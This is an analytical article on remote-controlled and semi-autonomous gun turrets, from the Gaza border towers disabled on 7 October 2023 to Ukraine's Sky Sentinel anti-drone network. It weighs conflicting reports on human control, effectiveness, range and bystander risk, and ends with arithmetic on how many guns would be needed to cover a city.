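The lookout, the shift commander and often the battalion commander judged the same picture, so if a farmer's tool looked like a rifle on it, all three could make the same mistake. This shared picture weakens what looks like a stronger check than the single button press in Kyiv. Colonel Tal Braun, who commanded the training school, said that no graduate had ever failed to carry out a shooting. That reflects the operators' willingness to fire, not how often they chose the right person.

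A senior Israeli official quoted by Defense Industry Daily said in 2007 that "nobody has any business approaching our border fence". The designers of the Korean SGR-A1 made a similar assumption about the DMZ, but it fits Gaza much less well. More than two million people live in the strip, and the army taught its lookouts to recognise people who regularly came near the fence. The army refused to say how many people the operators had shot in the first two years. Haaretz thought the number was several dozen, but without names or dates outsiders can't check how many of them were armed.

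Early reports made the guns sound more independent than this. Opall-Rome (2007), in *Israel Wants Robotic Guns, Missiles To Guard Gaza Border*, wrote of "automated kill zones" around Gaza. JTA's *Israel developing auto Gaza defenses* (2007) described automatic sensors that would "shoot anything" entering the border strip, but correctly added that a remote operator could authorise destroying whatever the sensors found. The Dish's *Robot Guns* (2007) quoted Opall-Rome's passage on firing, in which operators push a button after somebody has verified and authorised the target. Defense Industry Daily also reported that a human still had to fire the gun, "for now".

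That changed little in the following years. When Harris (2016) visited the fence for the American broadcaster NPR, soldiers in an observation room controlled the camera and the machine gun at the spot she saw. The World (2016) quotes a similar description by Human Rights Watch, in which the system detects movement and distant soldiers decide whether to shoot.

### The morning of 7 October 2023

The attack began with rockets, according to The Spokesman-Review. Sirens sounded just before 6:30, but rocket fire from Gaza was routine, so Israeli officers were not particularly alarmed and stayed below their lookout posts. Snipers shot at cameras along the border and drones blew up watchtowers, while the booms of Israel's Iron Dome air-defence system drowned out the noise.

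The Middle East Institute adds that drones dropped explosives on the generators of communications towers and on some of the remote-controlled guns. It also says Hamas jammed communications from the army's southern Gaza headquarters to stop it from alerting other troops, and that the largest barrage, about 3,000 rockets in 20 minutes, came after these attacks had started. Both sequences can be right if a smaller salvo set off the first sirens. The jamming is less certain than the drone strikes because the institute relied partly on Hamas's own footage, which is much better evidence of a drone hitting a tower than of a jammed radio.

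Estimates of the number of drones also differ. Hamas said it fired 35 single-use attack drones at the fence, according to The Independent's *The ‘kamikaze’ weapons Israel’s soldiers will fear most in Gaza*. Security experts who analysed the footage for The Spokesman-Review's article counted more than 100 drones. Hamas may have left out the commercial quadcopters that dropped explosives, since these are reusable.

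Reports of the damage range from serious to total. The Independent writes that Hamas destroyed many of the guns and disabled parts of the communications equipment, so that duty officers could no longer watch the border through their cameras. *Life and Death in the Hands of the Drone*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, claims that the drones paralysed the entire communications infrastructure and kept units from coordinating fighting and rescue work. "Entire" is probably too strong, because Hamas chose which videos to publish and had no reason to publish any in which a drone missed.

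If a gun survived but its camera or link was lost, the operator could do very little, because she could not see a target to aim at or show one to her commander for approval. Fibre-optic cable would have protected the signal from jamming, but not the camera, gun or power supply from attack. StrategyPage had warned in 2007 that attackers could destroy such a gun and many of the sensors unless the sensors detected them far enough away.

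### How much the broken network explains

More than a thousand fighters crossed the barrier that morning, according to PBS. In its first week of reporting, The New York Times reported more than 1,300 dead and more than 150 hostages. It blamed both the "vast blind spots" that opened when drones destroyed the towers and the attackers' detailed knowledge of Israel's secrets and weaknesses. The Independent's short answer to how Hamas got through was drones. The Israeli army and Shin Bet, the domestic security service, put more of the blame on intelligence. In The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*, both say their intelligence failed because they relied on technology at the expense of people. This admission deserves some weight because organisations seldom volunteer such faults.

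A rough calculation also suggests that the guns could not have stopped the attack even with every link intact. A thousand attackers spread evenly over 17 towers would be about 60 per gun. If each of the four firing seats could control only one gun at a time, as its single joystick suggests, at most four guns on the whole border could fire at once, though the army may have added seats after 2010. Approval was also slow. The procedure could take about two minutes, enough time for a pickup truck at 45 km/h to cross the zone covered by the heavy machine guns, which was about 1.5 km deep. The battalion commander could presumably have approved fire on everyone in sight once he understood what was happening, but Rafael and the army had built the system for a lone infiltrator or a small group.

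Losing the camera feeds was probably worse than losing the guns. With working cameras, commanders could have seen where the fence was open and sent troops there. The 2007 plan had kept infantry in reserve behind the towers, and a warning from the intelligence services the night before would have given commanders time to bring that infantry forward. The network and intelligence failures therefore made each other worse, because the army lost its view of the border on a morning when, as far as it knew, it had little reason to keep many soldiers there. The barrier's reputation can't have helped. AFP's *Snipers, drones, bulldozers* (2023) reports that Israel had long thought the $1.1 billion barrier impenetrable.

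The army has since started sending some alarms directly to soldiers in the field. Ynet's *Seconds that save lives* describes software that analyses video from hundreds of sensors and cameras and sends these alerts. An army representative gave the example of an anti-tank launch warning that reached a soldier within two seconds. The alerts no longer have to wait for somebody in a control room to notice them, although they still need a working sensor and link. The article describes the army's network in general and doesn't say how much of it covers the Gaza border.

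### When the link goes down

An attacker can disarm many posts at once by breaking the links that let a few people guard a long border. The Gaza guns stopped working when they lost contact, and fighters got through.

A gun that kept firing without its operator might have hit some of the attackers. It would also have fired at anyone its software could label only as "person", which on 7 October included hostages being taken into Gaza and Israelis trying to reach them. If a gun fires by itself whenever its link fails, anyone who can jam the link can remove human control, even on a quiet day with farmers in view, and the gun's owner will have to account for any deaths.

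Designers can try to avoid the choice by adding a second link on a separate route, though the two may still share a mast or a generator. They can post a crew close enough to take over by hand, as the South Koreans did at Cheorwon, but this loses much of the saving in soldiers. Or they can let the gun fire on its own for a few minutes, within a marked area, at one class of target, such as incoming drones. A commander who allows this is approving targets he hasn't seen, a risk that is reasonable for a drone over an empty field but not for people beside a fence.

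Jamming makes autonomy more attractive because a gun whose own software chooses targets doesn't need a link to a command post. A jammer drowns a radio signal in stronger noise, and guns on a front line are vulnerable because they are often closer to the enemy than to their own command post. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so a jammer one kilometre from the gun produces a signal there 100 times stronger than that of an equally powerful transmitter ten kilometres away. Engineers can focus the signal into a narrow beam, change frequencies or lay cable, but all of these cost money, and cable doesn't suit a gun that has to move.

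The two kinds of failure also harm different people. When a gun stops working, the defender's own soldiers and civilians die, and investigators and newspapers examine the failure for years. An autonomous gun that fires at the wrong target will mostly kill people on the other side of the fence, and its owner may never publish how many. A ministry whose guns have just stopped working will therefore be tempted to accept the risk that autonomous ones will kill the wrong people.

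The attack of 7 October, however, gives only limited support to the case for autonomy. Most of the damage that Hamas showed was physical, and software can't aim a gun whose camera is broken. Autonomous firing would have helped only where the link had failed but the gun, its camera and its power supply still worked.

### Intruders in the network

Operators soon notice a jammed link or a wrecked tower, but an intruder in the network can leave it running and change the information it carries. This may be more dangerous because everyone keeps trusting the screens.

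The best public evidence on this comes from *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. The report reviewed records of tests that the Defense Department carried out on its own weapons between 2012 and 2017. Testers found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems then under development. In one case, two people got into a system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, where it could see what the operators saw and interfere with the system. On a networked turret, that would undermine the human in the loop, since an operator shown a false picture could approve a shot at a target that isn't there.

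Operators often failed to notice intrusions. One team worked undetected for several weeks. Another rebooted a system to imitate an attack, and the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed anyway. On a third system, the intrusion alarm was always red, so operators had learned to ignore it. Old weaknesses also went unfixed, and one programme had corrected only one of the 20 that an earlier test had found.

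Some programme officials called the tests unrealistic because testers received inside information about the systems. Test organisations replied that real attackers have months or years, while most tests last a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The testers have the better argument, especially as they mostly used simple methods. But GAO named no weapons, for security reasons. It also warned that its examples do not apply to every system and that developers may fix a weakness before a weapon enters service. The findings are at least eight years old and describe American weapons in general rather than border guns.

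Progress since then has been uneven. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that the department was testing more and earlier. But of the five programmes whose contracts it examined, three had signed contracts with no cybersecurity requirements, and a contractor has to deliver only what is in the contract. GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps write guidance on including these requirements in contracts. The Army did so in 2022. In May 2026 Navy officials said they expected to finish their guidance, including the Marine Corps' part, by the end of fiscal year 2028, more than seven years after the recommendation.

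Late testing also continues. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that two programmes to modernise the B-52 bomber, one for its engines and one for its radar, each plan to run two key cybersecurity tests after production starts. Department guidance recommended running them during development, when faults are easier to fix. A bomber is very different from a gun tower, but if an army buys dozens of identical turrets before testing them properly, any fault in the design will be in every one.

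### Remote guns in the West Bank

In September 2022 the Israeli army installed a smaller remote gun at a checkpoint in Hebron, a Palestinian city in the occupied West Bank where Israeli settlers also live. It can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, which are less likely to kill than ordinary ammunition. OECD's *Israel Deploys AI-Controlled Machine Gun at Hebron Checkpoint* (2022), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says the gun tracks and fires at targets autonomously. Software wrote that summary, so it is less trustworthy than the Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022), which describes the West Bank guns as remote-controlled. Most likely, the gun's software tracks people and a soldier decides when to fire.

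Human rights groups and local activists objected that the gun could hurt civilians in a crowded place. The shopkeeper Hussein al Muzyeen told the Los Angeles Times that he and his neighbours keep their doors and windows shut, presumably against tear gas, and "know not to open anything."

The argument that a soldier out of danger can hold his fire longer is stronger here than it was at Cheorwon. But he also risks nothing by firing, and if he believes the ammunition won't kill, he may well fire more often. Tear gas also spreads to people he didn't aim at, however well the software tracks the target. Deciding what the gun should do if it loses its link to the operator is easier here than on a border, because a checkpoint normally has soldiers who can take over if the gun stops.

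In late 2024, Middle East Eye's *Israel to deploy automated weapons in occupied West Bank, report says* relayed an Israeli Army Radio report that the army now planned to install dozens of Roeh-Yoreh towers, which carry lethal guns, at settlement entrances and other control points in the West Bank, and that production had begun. The stated aim was to prevent armed attacks and infiltrations into the settlements, which are illegal under international law. Army Radio noted that the same system had done little to stop the attack from Gaza a year earlier.

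The decision makes more sense if the army expects lone gunmen and small groups in the West Bank, since the towers work best against such attackers. Small drones could still disable the towers, as they did in Gaza. And because people use a settlement entrance every day, an operator there can't presume, as the official did in 2007, that nobody has any business approaching.

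## Ukraine's linked anti-drone turrets

Ukraine puts guns on towers to shoot down drones, whereas Hamas used small drones to disable the gun towers on the Gaza fence. The targets are uncrewed, so an operator never has to judge whether a distant figure is a farmer or a fighter. The harder questions are how many drones the guns hit and where the bullets land. The best-known of these guns, the Sky Sentinel, went from a single prototype to a network in Kyiv in about 17 months. Officials, fundraisers and the company that runs the network have published figures about it that often conflict.

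### From one prototype to a network

In May 2025, *AI-Powered Turret That Hunts Russian Missiles and Drones* (Kabachynskyi, UNITED24 Media) described the trailer-mounted gun. One prototype had shot down four Shaheds at the front, and in field tests the gun had hit targets a fifth the size of a Shahed. Its Ukrainian developers had written all the software but relied on foreign rangefinders and targeting equipment. They hoped to build dozens a month. The lead developer expected this to be hard, because slack in the joints is easier to find and remove in one gun than in a whole production run.

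Donated turrets, at least, arrived more slowly than that. The company AWT Bavaria gave $150,000, the price of one turret, in May 2025. *The O-LEGACY 1302 air defense unit protects Ukrainian cities* (2025), published by UNITED24, the Ukrainian state's fundraising platform, reported in November that the gun was on combat duty. By October 2026 UNITED24 had collected about $3.3 million for 22 turrets, according to RBC-Ukraine's *У Києві працюють понад 12 турелей Sky Sentinel*. Five of the 22 went to an anti-aircraft machine-gun battalion in the Sumy region, on the Russian border, and UNITED24 (2026) reported in August that one of the five was already on duty.

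The guns became urgent when Russia began sending jet drones against Kyiv in large numbers towards the end of the summer. The Kyiv Independent reported that these were too fast for most interceptor drones, which until recently had brought down the majority of Shaheds. Faster interceptors need cheap jet engines, which Western suppliers probably can't provide in the necessary numbers. After strikes on one of Kyiv's bridges, the authorities hurried turrets into the capital. The Air Force had doubted such guns until then. "I myself was very sceptical," its spokesman Yurii Ihnat admits in Infobae's *Ucrania incorpora armas robóticas con Inteligencia Artificial* (2026).

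The first gun that the BBC journalists saw in Kyiv stands on a concrete pedestal about three metres high, which holds its electronics, power supply and communications equipment. It still finds and aims at drones as the developers described in 2025. The operators now run dozens of turrets from their underground post. According to Charter 97's *Private Air Defense Systems Have Started Operating In Ukraine* (2026), which summarises a report by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, operators can be hundreds of kilometres from their guns. Operators in one room could therefore cover Kharkiv one night and Kyiv the next. This would reduce the number of operators needed, though by much less if both cities were attacked at once.

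### Twelve turrets or seventeen

President Zelensky announced on 4 October that Ukraine had installed "12-plus" turrets in Kyiv and would install eight more in the surrounding region, according to Meduza's *Kyiv starts installing turrets to defend against jet-powered drones* (2026). Many later reports dropped the "plus". Carmine Sky's representative then told the BBC journalists, whose report appeared on 20 November, that Kyiv already had 17. The numbers are consistent, because Zelensky gave a minimum and the company had several weeks to add a few guns. Some of the 17 may also be among the eight planned for the region, since one gun the journalists visited is on the city's outskirts.

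In the report that Inshe.tv republished, the BBC also wrote that several dozen automated turrets protect Kyiv, which is harder to reconcile with 17. The journalists may have counted other makes of gun, or all the turrets that the command post runs, some of which are probably in other regions, such as Kharkiv, where the company had worked earlier. Seventeen is the better figure for Sky Sentinels in Kyiv because it comes from their operators, although the operators also have a service to sell.

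It is less clear who owns the guns. UNITED24 announced on 5 October that its donors had paid for the turrets in Kyiv, while the BBC credited Carmine Sky with deploying the network. Both accounts can be true, because the Air Force can lend state equipment to private operators. But when a company employee shoots down a drone with a donated gun, the military, the private companies or both could count the kill in their totals.

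### Who presses the button

Kabachynskyi's description of the turret as working by itself is mostly a claim about aiming. He wrote that once soldiers feed the turret radar data, it finds the drone, tracks it, calculates the shot and fires, "All on its own." Read alone, this describes a gun with no human in the loop, but just before it he explains that by "itself" he means no soldier has to aim by hand. In his introduction, he uses the more cautious phrase "almost entirely on its own".

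The 2026 reports about Carmine Sky agree. Deutsche Welle and both BBC reports described an operator who confirms before the turrets open fire, and Deutsche Welle called the turrets semi-autonomous. RBC-Ukraine wrote in October that the turret opens fire by itself, but its report adds no independent evidence because it took its description from UNITED24 Media, and the details closely match Kabachynskyi's 2025 article.

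The evidence that Ihnat said the guns can fire without an operator also looks weaker now. Babel's *Ukrainian military shoots down Russian jet UAVs from robotic turrets* attributes this to him only in a paraphrase. Kyiv Independent and UNN's *Air Force reported the first shootdowns of Russian jet-powered drones by turrets* quote him directly about aiming, saying that artificial intelligence has eliminated human error and makes it possible to target jet drones. Babel also gave the calibre of the guns as 50 mm instead of .50 inches, so the article was probably written in a hurry. Ihnat may still have said this about firing, but a paraphrase is weaker evidence than what the BBC journalists saw at the command post.

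There is fairly good evidence that Carmine Sky's guns keep a human in the loop. The company and Brigadier General Andrii Lebedenko, the deputy commander-in-chief, both say that Air Command must first permit fire, but the journalists had less opportunity to check this. It is unclear whether the software could fire if somebody switched off the confirmation step, whether the soldiers in Sumy follow the same rule as the company's employees in Kyiv, or what a gun does if its link fails during an attack.

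### The private air-defence scheme

A government experiment allows Carmine Sky to run machine guns in a capital city. Lebedenko, who had the idea for it, told the BBC that the number of sites needing protection had grown from 150 to 500, then to perhaps 2,000 and 10,000, and that the armed forces couldn't keep up. In June 2025 the government let local volunteer units form air-defence groups from people the army can't mobilise, such as veterans and men aged 18 to 25. It extended the experiment to companies that November, and in March 2026 it allowed the state to lend them weapons and ammunition. The experiment runs until November 2027.

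A company applies to the Ministry of Defence and must show that it can store air-defence equipment and is ready to buy it. Its recruits must pass psychiatric and drug examinations and have no criminal record or ties to Russia. As of mid-May 2026, according to Nasha Niva's translation of the BBC report, about 40 enterprises had applied, almost 30 had permission and about ten had joined the national air-defence system. Slightly less than half of those that had joined were on duty. The applicants included seaports, water utilities, the national railway and a confectionery factory.

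Most of Carmine Sky's staff were civilians, including couriers, police officers and taxi drivers, according to Focus's *Турелі для протидії дронам РФ*. Their status under the laws of war is unclear. Serhii Beskrestnov, a government adviser on defence technology, thought the private project appeared before similar state ones because businesses act faster and have less bureaucracy.

Forbes Ukraine estimated that protecting one site initially costs at least $451,000, including installation and staff. That is about the price of three Sky Sentinels. Valerii Kacharga, who runs another operator, Gvardiya, said that a drone hit can cost a business up to $565,000 and that protection costs 2–7% of that. If he meant a monthly fee, the service pays for itself if it prevents one such hit every 14 to 50 months. But Kacharga is selling the service, and the calculation assumes that the guns work. He also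 complained that municipal utilities are slow to sign contracts. Such a scheme will tend to protect sites whose owners have money and can decide quickly, which may not be the sites a city needs most.

The BBC also reported that Carmine Sky's head, Yehor Karniyenko, is a friend and former employee of Mykhailo Fedorov, who became defence minister in January 2026. Karniyenko denies receiving any favours and says he applied long before Fedorov took office. In March Fedorov published a video on the effectiveness of private air defence that named the company and showed its guns at work. None of this is evidence of wrongdoing, but it is a good reason for someone other than the ministry and the company to count the results.

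### The Brave1 turret at the front

Soldiers nearer the fighting have a different gun, an AI turret that Fedorov announced in May 2026. It comes from a participant in Brave1, the government's programme for defence technology companies. Interfax-Ukraine's *AI turret for drone interception deployed on front lines* (2026) reports that soldiers of the K-2 Brigade were the first to use it in combat and that more than ten units now had it. That figure refers to military units, so the number of turrets could be much higher.

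Fedorov stressed that the gun can destroy drones steered through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them in flight. Jamming has no effect on these drones, so front-line units must shoot them, catch them in nets or otherwise stop them physically. Even units with good jammers therefore have a reason to want a gun that aims itself.

Fedorov says that an operator confirms the kill with a button, as in Kyiv, although the article's opening describes a turret that can detect and engage drones autonomously. It is unclear whether the Brave1 turrets share tracks with each other, as Kyiv's guns share radar data. Fedorov presented them as part of a "small" air-defence system that Ukraine was still building.

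### What the guns have shot down

Carmine Sky put the effectiveness of its Sky Sentinels at 85%, according to Unmanned Airspace's *C-UAS-as-a-service*. The company's spokesperson added that anything entering a turret's range "won't fly any further", which would mean 100% effectiveness. The lower figure is more believable, but it means little without knowing how the company calculated it.

Suppose 100 drones pass within two kilometres of a turret in a month. Fog hides 20 of them. The Air Force withholds permission to fire at another 15 because Ukrainian aircraft are nearby, and five more go past while the operator is busy with a different gun. The turret fires at the remaining 60 and brings down 51. The company could truthfully report a success rate of 85%, even though 49 of the 100 drones got through. The number of drones that came within range and flew on is missing, and without it nobody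 outside the network can say how much protection a turret gives.

The Ministry of Defence has published totals instead. On 30 October Vivdych (2026), in *Dozens of Russian drones fell to gun turrets over Kyiv*, reported the ministry's claim that turrets had shot down dozens of drones over the capital in a month. The ministry also credited turrets in a private project with more than 60 targets. Vivdych noted that the ministry had given the same figure on 14 October for all private teams, and at least one of them, Gvardiya, uses interceptor drones as well as guns. Interceptor drones may therefore account for some of the 60.

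Lebedenko told the BBC that private teams had shot down about 50 drones by the end of May. If their total was only a little over 60 in mid-October, they had added perhaps a dozen in four and a half months. Yet a private company's turrets reportedly shot down dozens over Kyiv in about one month. Perhaps the ministry counted the Kyiv guns as the military's, or kept quoting an old total. "More than 60" could also mean a much larger number. Adding these figures together would be a mistake.

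Ihnat gave the most useful assessment on 7 October, when an interviewer asked him whether the turrets explained an increase in jet drones shot down. "Not thanks to this," he replied, according to InternetUA's *Боротьба з реактивними БПЛА* (2026). He said the turrets' percentage was still rather low because Ukraine needed more of them. This suggests that he meant their share of all drones shot down rather than their hit rate, which would not contradict the company's 85%. His modest assessment is more credible because an air force spokesman would normally have reason to praise a new weapon.

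The scale of the Russian attacks supports him. He had said two days earlier that Russia was launching about 50 jet drones a night. On 1 November alone, Ukrainian air defences neutralised 280 drones of all kinds, according to UA.News' *The Ministry of Defense plans to integrate air defense systems*. Other defences have also shot down far more drones than the turrets. After a mass attack around June, a regional official named Kalashnyk credited turrets among other weapons, and said that operators in a separate anti-drone project, Clean Sky, had shot down nearly 100 drones in that attack, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine deploys newest automated remote-controlled turrets in Kyiv Oblast*. The turrets' few dozen kills in a month are a small contribution by comparison, although a dozen or so short-range guns could only fire at drones that flew close to them.

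Carmine Sky claimed to have shot down a jet drone with a turret in the spring, and Lebedenko included some in his total for the end of May, but several headlines in October called that month's jet drones the first that turrets had shot down. They may have included the first Geran-5, or may just have been the first the Air Force announced. The BBC journalists add that the guns have also hit cruise missiles, but they treat these hits as exceptions that owed a lot to the operator's luck.

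UNITED24 Media defends the guns partly on price. It reports that a jet drone costs Russia $100,000 to $200,000, so a reusable gun costs about as much as one drone. Together, the Kyiv turrets shoot down dozens of drones a month, so they could well have destroyed drones worth more than the turrets themselves. But Ukraine's real gain is the damage it avoids, and nobody can estimate that without knowing which drones would have hit something. A better test would compare how often Russian drones hit bridges with turrets with how often they hit similar bridges without them, in the same weeks and weather.

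### One kilometre or two

Carmine Sky puts the guns' range at two kilometres. Its representative called anything beyond that "holy random", though the guns have occasionally hit targets further away. Ihnat gave a shorter range, up to a kilometre in one interview and a little over a kilometre in another. The Russian report *Киев установил Sky Sentinel против «Гераней»* (Lenta.ru, 2026) gives 1,500 metres for the machine gun.

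Ihnat and the company may have different targets in mind, since he was answering questions about jet drones and its main business had been ordinary Shaheds. A heavy machine-gun bullet takes well over a second to travel a kilometre. In a second and a half, a drone at 600 km/h covers 250 metres, and one at 180 km/h covers 75. Any change of course during that time throws off the aim, especially against the faster drone. The bullet also slows in flight, so it takes much more than twice as long to travel two kilometres. Ihnat's figure is therefore safer for planning against jet drones.

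He said even that requires suitable weather and a drone approaching at a convenient angle, and that the chance of a hit drops considerably if the drone is already diving. Anatolii Khrapchynskyi, an Air Force reserve officer who works in the defence industry, was more optimistic in NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026). He said that turrets hit jet drones in the last phase of an attack, when the drones come down low, and that one drone had slowed as it approached a bridge in Kyiv. Both men can be right, because a drone that comes in low and slows down is easier to hit than one that dives steeply. Neither gave figures for how often Russian drones approach in each way.

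Fog is a more predictable problem, and it can take away most of the range of all the guns in a city on the same morning. The company that runs the guns admits that fog shortens their useful range to about 500 metres, while UNITED24 told donors that they can detect targets even in difficult weather. The company is the better source here because the admission doesn't help its business, and the U.S. Army's paper on the turret also lists bad weather among its weaknesses. Early November had been overcast and sometimes foggy around Kyiv, and the BBC journalists visited in drizzle and grey mist.

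This is why Beskrestnov described a turret as protection for a single site, such as a bridge, warehouse or substation, not for a city. The developers' estimate that 10 to 30 turrets would protect a city makes sense only if it refers to the city's most important sites. Both Beskrestnov and Carmine Sky call the guns a last line of defence. Ihnat says fighter aircraft have the main role against jet drones, and that F-16 pilots often have to use their cannons because they have very few missiles.

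### Bullets and wreckage over a city

The Sky Sentinel's gun fires 750 to 850 rounds a minute, or about 13 a second. Most of those bullets will miss even when the gun brings down the drone. A Russian turret called Kalitka needed 37 rounds to destroy one Ukrainian drone, according to Lenta.ru, and a Ukrainian gun firing at a faster target could easily use more. NV's headline mentions "shrapnel clouds", but Kabachynskyi describes conventional bullets, which don't burst near the drone. A bullet that misses flies on, possibly for several kilometres.

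Khrapchynskyi told worried residents that the turrets fire only into the air and never towards apartment windows, but this doesn't establish where the bullets fall. He also said the guns work best when a drone is low. To hit a low drone, the barrel has to point closer to the horizon. The guns at the bridges at least have some open water around them. Carmine Sky's representative told the BBC journalists that a bullet does not choose its target. The company considers its new laser weapon, the Blysk, safer for people nearby than the guns. The Blysk went on duty in early November, but the company had not yet claimed any kills with it when the BBC published its report.

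Wreckage is a danger with any weapon that stops a drone, including lasers. Khrapchynskyi warned that a falling drone's warhead can explode at window height and cause severe casualties. Ukrainian authorities tell people to keep two walls between themselves and the street, and UNIAN's *ЗСУ вже збивають "Герань-5" з роботизованих турелей* reports Beskrestnov's advice to stay away from windows during an alert. The warhead of a drone that isn't shot down usually explodes at the target, so turrets mostly change where the explosion happens. That helps if the drone falls into a river before reaching a bridge, but does harm if it falls on a block of flats instead of reaching an empty warehouse.

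Lebedenko said in the spring that private air defence had caused no injuries to bystanders, no damage to civilian property and no friendly fire. However, he created the scheme, and he was speaking months before the rapid deployment in Kyiv. About two-thirds of the kills up to then had been in the south and in the Kharkiv region. It remains unclear whether the Kyiv guns have since hurt anyone, and investigators would often struggle to find out, because a doctor can remove a piece of metal from a patient without knowing whether it came from a drone, an interceptor or a machine gun. The Russian attack on Kyiv on 20 November killed seven people and injured 17, according to UA.News, which does not break down the casualties by cause.

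### Guns that anyone can photograph

A gun on a three-metre concrete pedestal beside a busy road is hard to hide. RBC-Ukraine reports that the Air Force asked people not to publish photographs of air defences on bridges, because Russia then attacks them. Such pictures spread quickly. In June, Lenta.ru had republished a Telegram channel's footage of a Sky Sentinel on its stand. A photograph with a recognisable building in the background may be enough to locate a turret.

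Officials and the company also publicise the guns. Zelensky announced roughly how many there were, Ihnat said on television that some were on bridges, and UNITED24 needs pictures and success stories to raise money for more. The BBC withheld the location of one turret, called the Monolith by Carmine Sky, but described it as a large obelisk decorated like an object from a computer game. The company had planned to put it in the Chernobyl zone, on a route that Russian drones use, but moved it to Kyiv after the attacks in September and October. The company's representative said that, if he remembered correctly, it had shot down five drones.

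The Gaza towers had the same weakness, since Hamas knew where they stood and attacked them first. A Sky Sentinel has a better chance of surviving because it can shoot at small drones, which the Gaza guns could not. But the site the Monolith guards has also come under attack from ballistic missiles, which a machine gun won't stop. The prototype's trailer would have let a crew move the gun after somebody photographed it. A concrete base gives the gun a steadier mount and permanent power and communications, but fixes it in place. It is unclear how many turrets Ukraine has lost this way. If Russia starts destroying them systematically, the price of $150,000 per gun will seem less cheap.

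### Joining the air defences together

In early November Defence Minister Yevhen Khmara, who had succeeded Fedorov, visited air-defence units and discussed joining several missile systems, including the Western-supplied NASAMS and IRIS-T, in one command network. The UA.News article on the visit describes a discussion of the possibility, although it calls this a plan. Khmara also inspected turret positions and heard that the guns had shot down Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones. It's unclear whether the network would include the turrets.

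Private turret operators already exchange target data with the Air Force. The Jerusalem Post, citing the BBC, reported that Ukraine also has software called Sky Map, which uses radar, other sensors and video to detect threats and help the air defences. A command network would let commanders assign weapons as well as share what the sensors detect. They could leave a slow, low drone to a machine gun and save a scarce missile for a target that no gun can reach. They could also avoid firing two missiles at one drone while another gets through.

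The turrets might benefit most from being allowed to fire more often. Ihnat explained that ground-based air defences can't work in areas where Ukrainian aircraft are hunting drones, because they might hit their own pilots. If the Air Force had a shared, accurate picture of where each aircraft is, it could stop only the guns near a fighter from firing, and only while it passes. But if that picture is late or leaves out an aircraft, Air Command could clear a gun to fire while a Ukrainian pilot is chasing the same drone.

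## How much area linked turrets can cover

A data link can bring a turret early warning of one drone and an order to leave another to its neighbour, but it doesn't extend the gun's range. Simple arithmetic gives an estimate of how much difference the link makes. The estimate assumes flat ground with no buildings in the way, identical guns, and drones that fly low, straight and at a steady speed. Most of these assumptions favour the defenders, so a real city would need more guns than the estimate suggests.

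### Guns needed for a city

Each gun can hit targets inside a circle of radius R. The circles have to overlap to cover an area without gaps, and the pattern that needs the fewest guns is a honeycomb with a gun at the centre of each cell. The largest hexagonal cell that fits inside the circle has an area of about 2.6 R², so covering an area A takes about A / (2.6 R²) guns. For a city of 840 km², roughly the size of Kyiv, this gives the following numbers of guns:

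| Effective range | Guns needed for the whole city | Most that 17 guns can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 81 | 25% |
| 1 km | 323 | 6% |
| 500 m | 1,290 | 2% |

The ranges are those Carmine Sky and the Air Force gave for Kyiv's guns, with 500 metres for fog, and 17 is the company's count of its turrets there. The last column assumes that no two circles overlap and none extends past the city limits. Halving the range quadruples the number of guns needed to cover the same area, and better data can't make up for that. In fog, 17 perfectly linked guns can reach only about 13 km².

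The formula also leaves out edge effects. A round town exactly twice as wide as one gun's circle needs seven guns, but the formula gives fewer than five. The error shrinks as the number of guns grows and is probably about a tenth for 81 guns.

Height makes a bigger difference. A gun with a range of 2 km can reach a drone flying at 1,500 metres only within a horizontal distance of about 1.3 km, which cuts the area the gun covers by more than half. A gun with a range of 1 km can't reach that drone at all. RBC-Ukraine notes that a Geran-5 can stay above a heavy machine gun's reach until it descends toward its target. This is a good reason to put guns beside the bridges and power stations that drones attack.

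The developers' estimate of 10 to 30 turrets per city could also hold for a smaller place. With a range of 2 km, 10 turrets cover about 100 km², enough for many towns in clear weather, and 30 cover about 310 km². With a range of 1 km, 30 turrets cover only 78 km².

Covering all of Kyiv with 81 turrets at $150,000 each would cost about $12 million, which is modest for a national air-defence budget. The bigger obstacles are that most places would be within reach of only one gun, that the city would need sites, crews and ammunition for all of them, and that bullets could come down almost anywhere.

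A ring around the city would take fewer guns. If the city were round, its boundary would be about 103 km long, and about 30 guns spaced 3.5 km apart would keep every low drone crossing the ring within range for at least 2 km of its flight. However, a drone that got past the ring would meet no more guns, and losing one gun would open a gap almost 3 km wide. The Gaza fence's defenders had the same problem when Hamas disabled their towers.

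### Earlier warning

A drone flying straight at a gun covers the last 2 km in 40 seconds at 180 km/h and in about 14 seconds at 500 km/h. With a link to distant sensors, the gun can spend more of that time shooting.

Suppose an unlinked turret has a camera that sees 5 degrees of the horizon and needs half a second to check each view. A full turn takes 72 views, or 36 seconds. By then the slow drone is almost overhead, and the fast one has already passed. If a distant sensor narrows the search to 20 degrees, the camera needs only four views, or two seconds. A warning from 50 km away would arrive about 17 minutes before the slow drone or six minutes before the fast one, enough time for Air Command to give permission and for an operator to get ready. The gun can still hit the slow drone for only 40 seconds and the fast one for only 14.

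Ukraine gets some of its early warning from microphones. In *Ukraine conflict*, Petrov reported from a London conference that a Ukrainian non-governmental organisation, Sky Fortress, began placing thousands of acoustic sensors near the front in the winter of 2022. Each is a flat box about 30 cm square containing an ordinary Android phone that continuously listens for approaching drones and missiles. The phone sends its data over the local mobile network to Virazh, the national air-defence command network. Turret operators in Kyiv may benefit indirectly, since the Air Force supplies them with targets.

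NSATU, the NATO command that coordinates aid and training for Ukraine, describes in *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026) how crews with tablets and anti-aircraft guns use the warnings. The paper puts the price of a sensor at $400 to $1,000 and the cost of a network of 9,500 sensors at less than $5 million. A network that size can listen for drones over a large part of a country. Five million dollars would buy about 33 Sky Sentinels, which could reach at most 415 km², about half the area of Kyiv.

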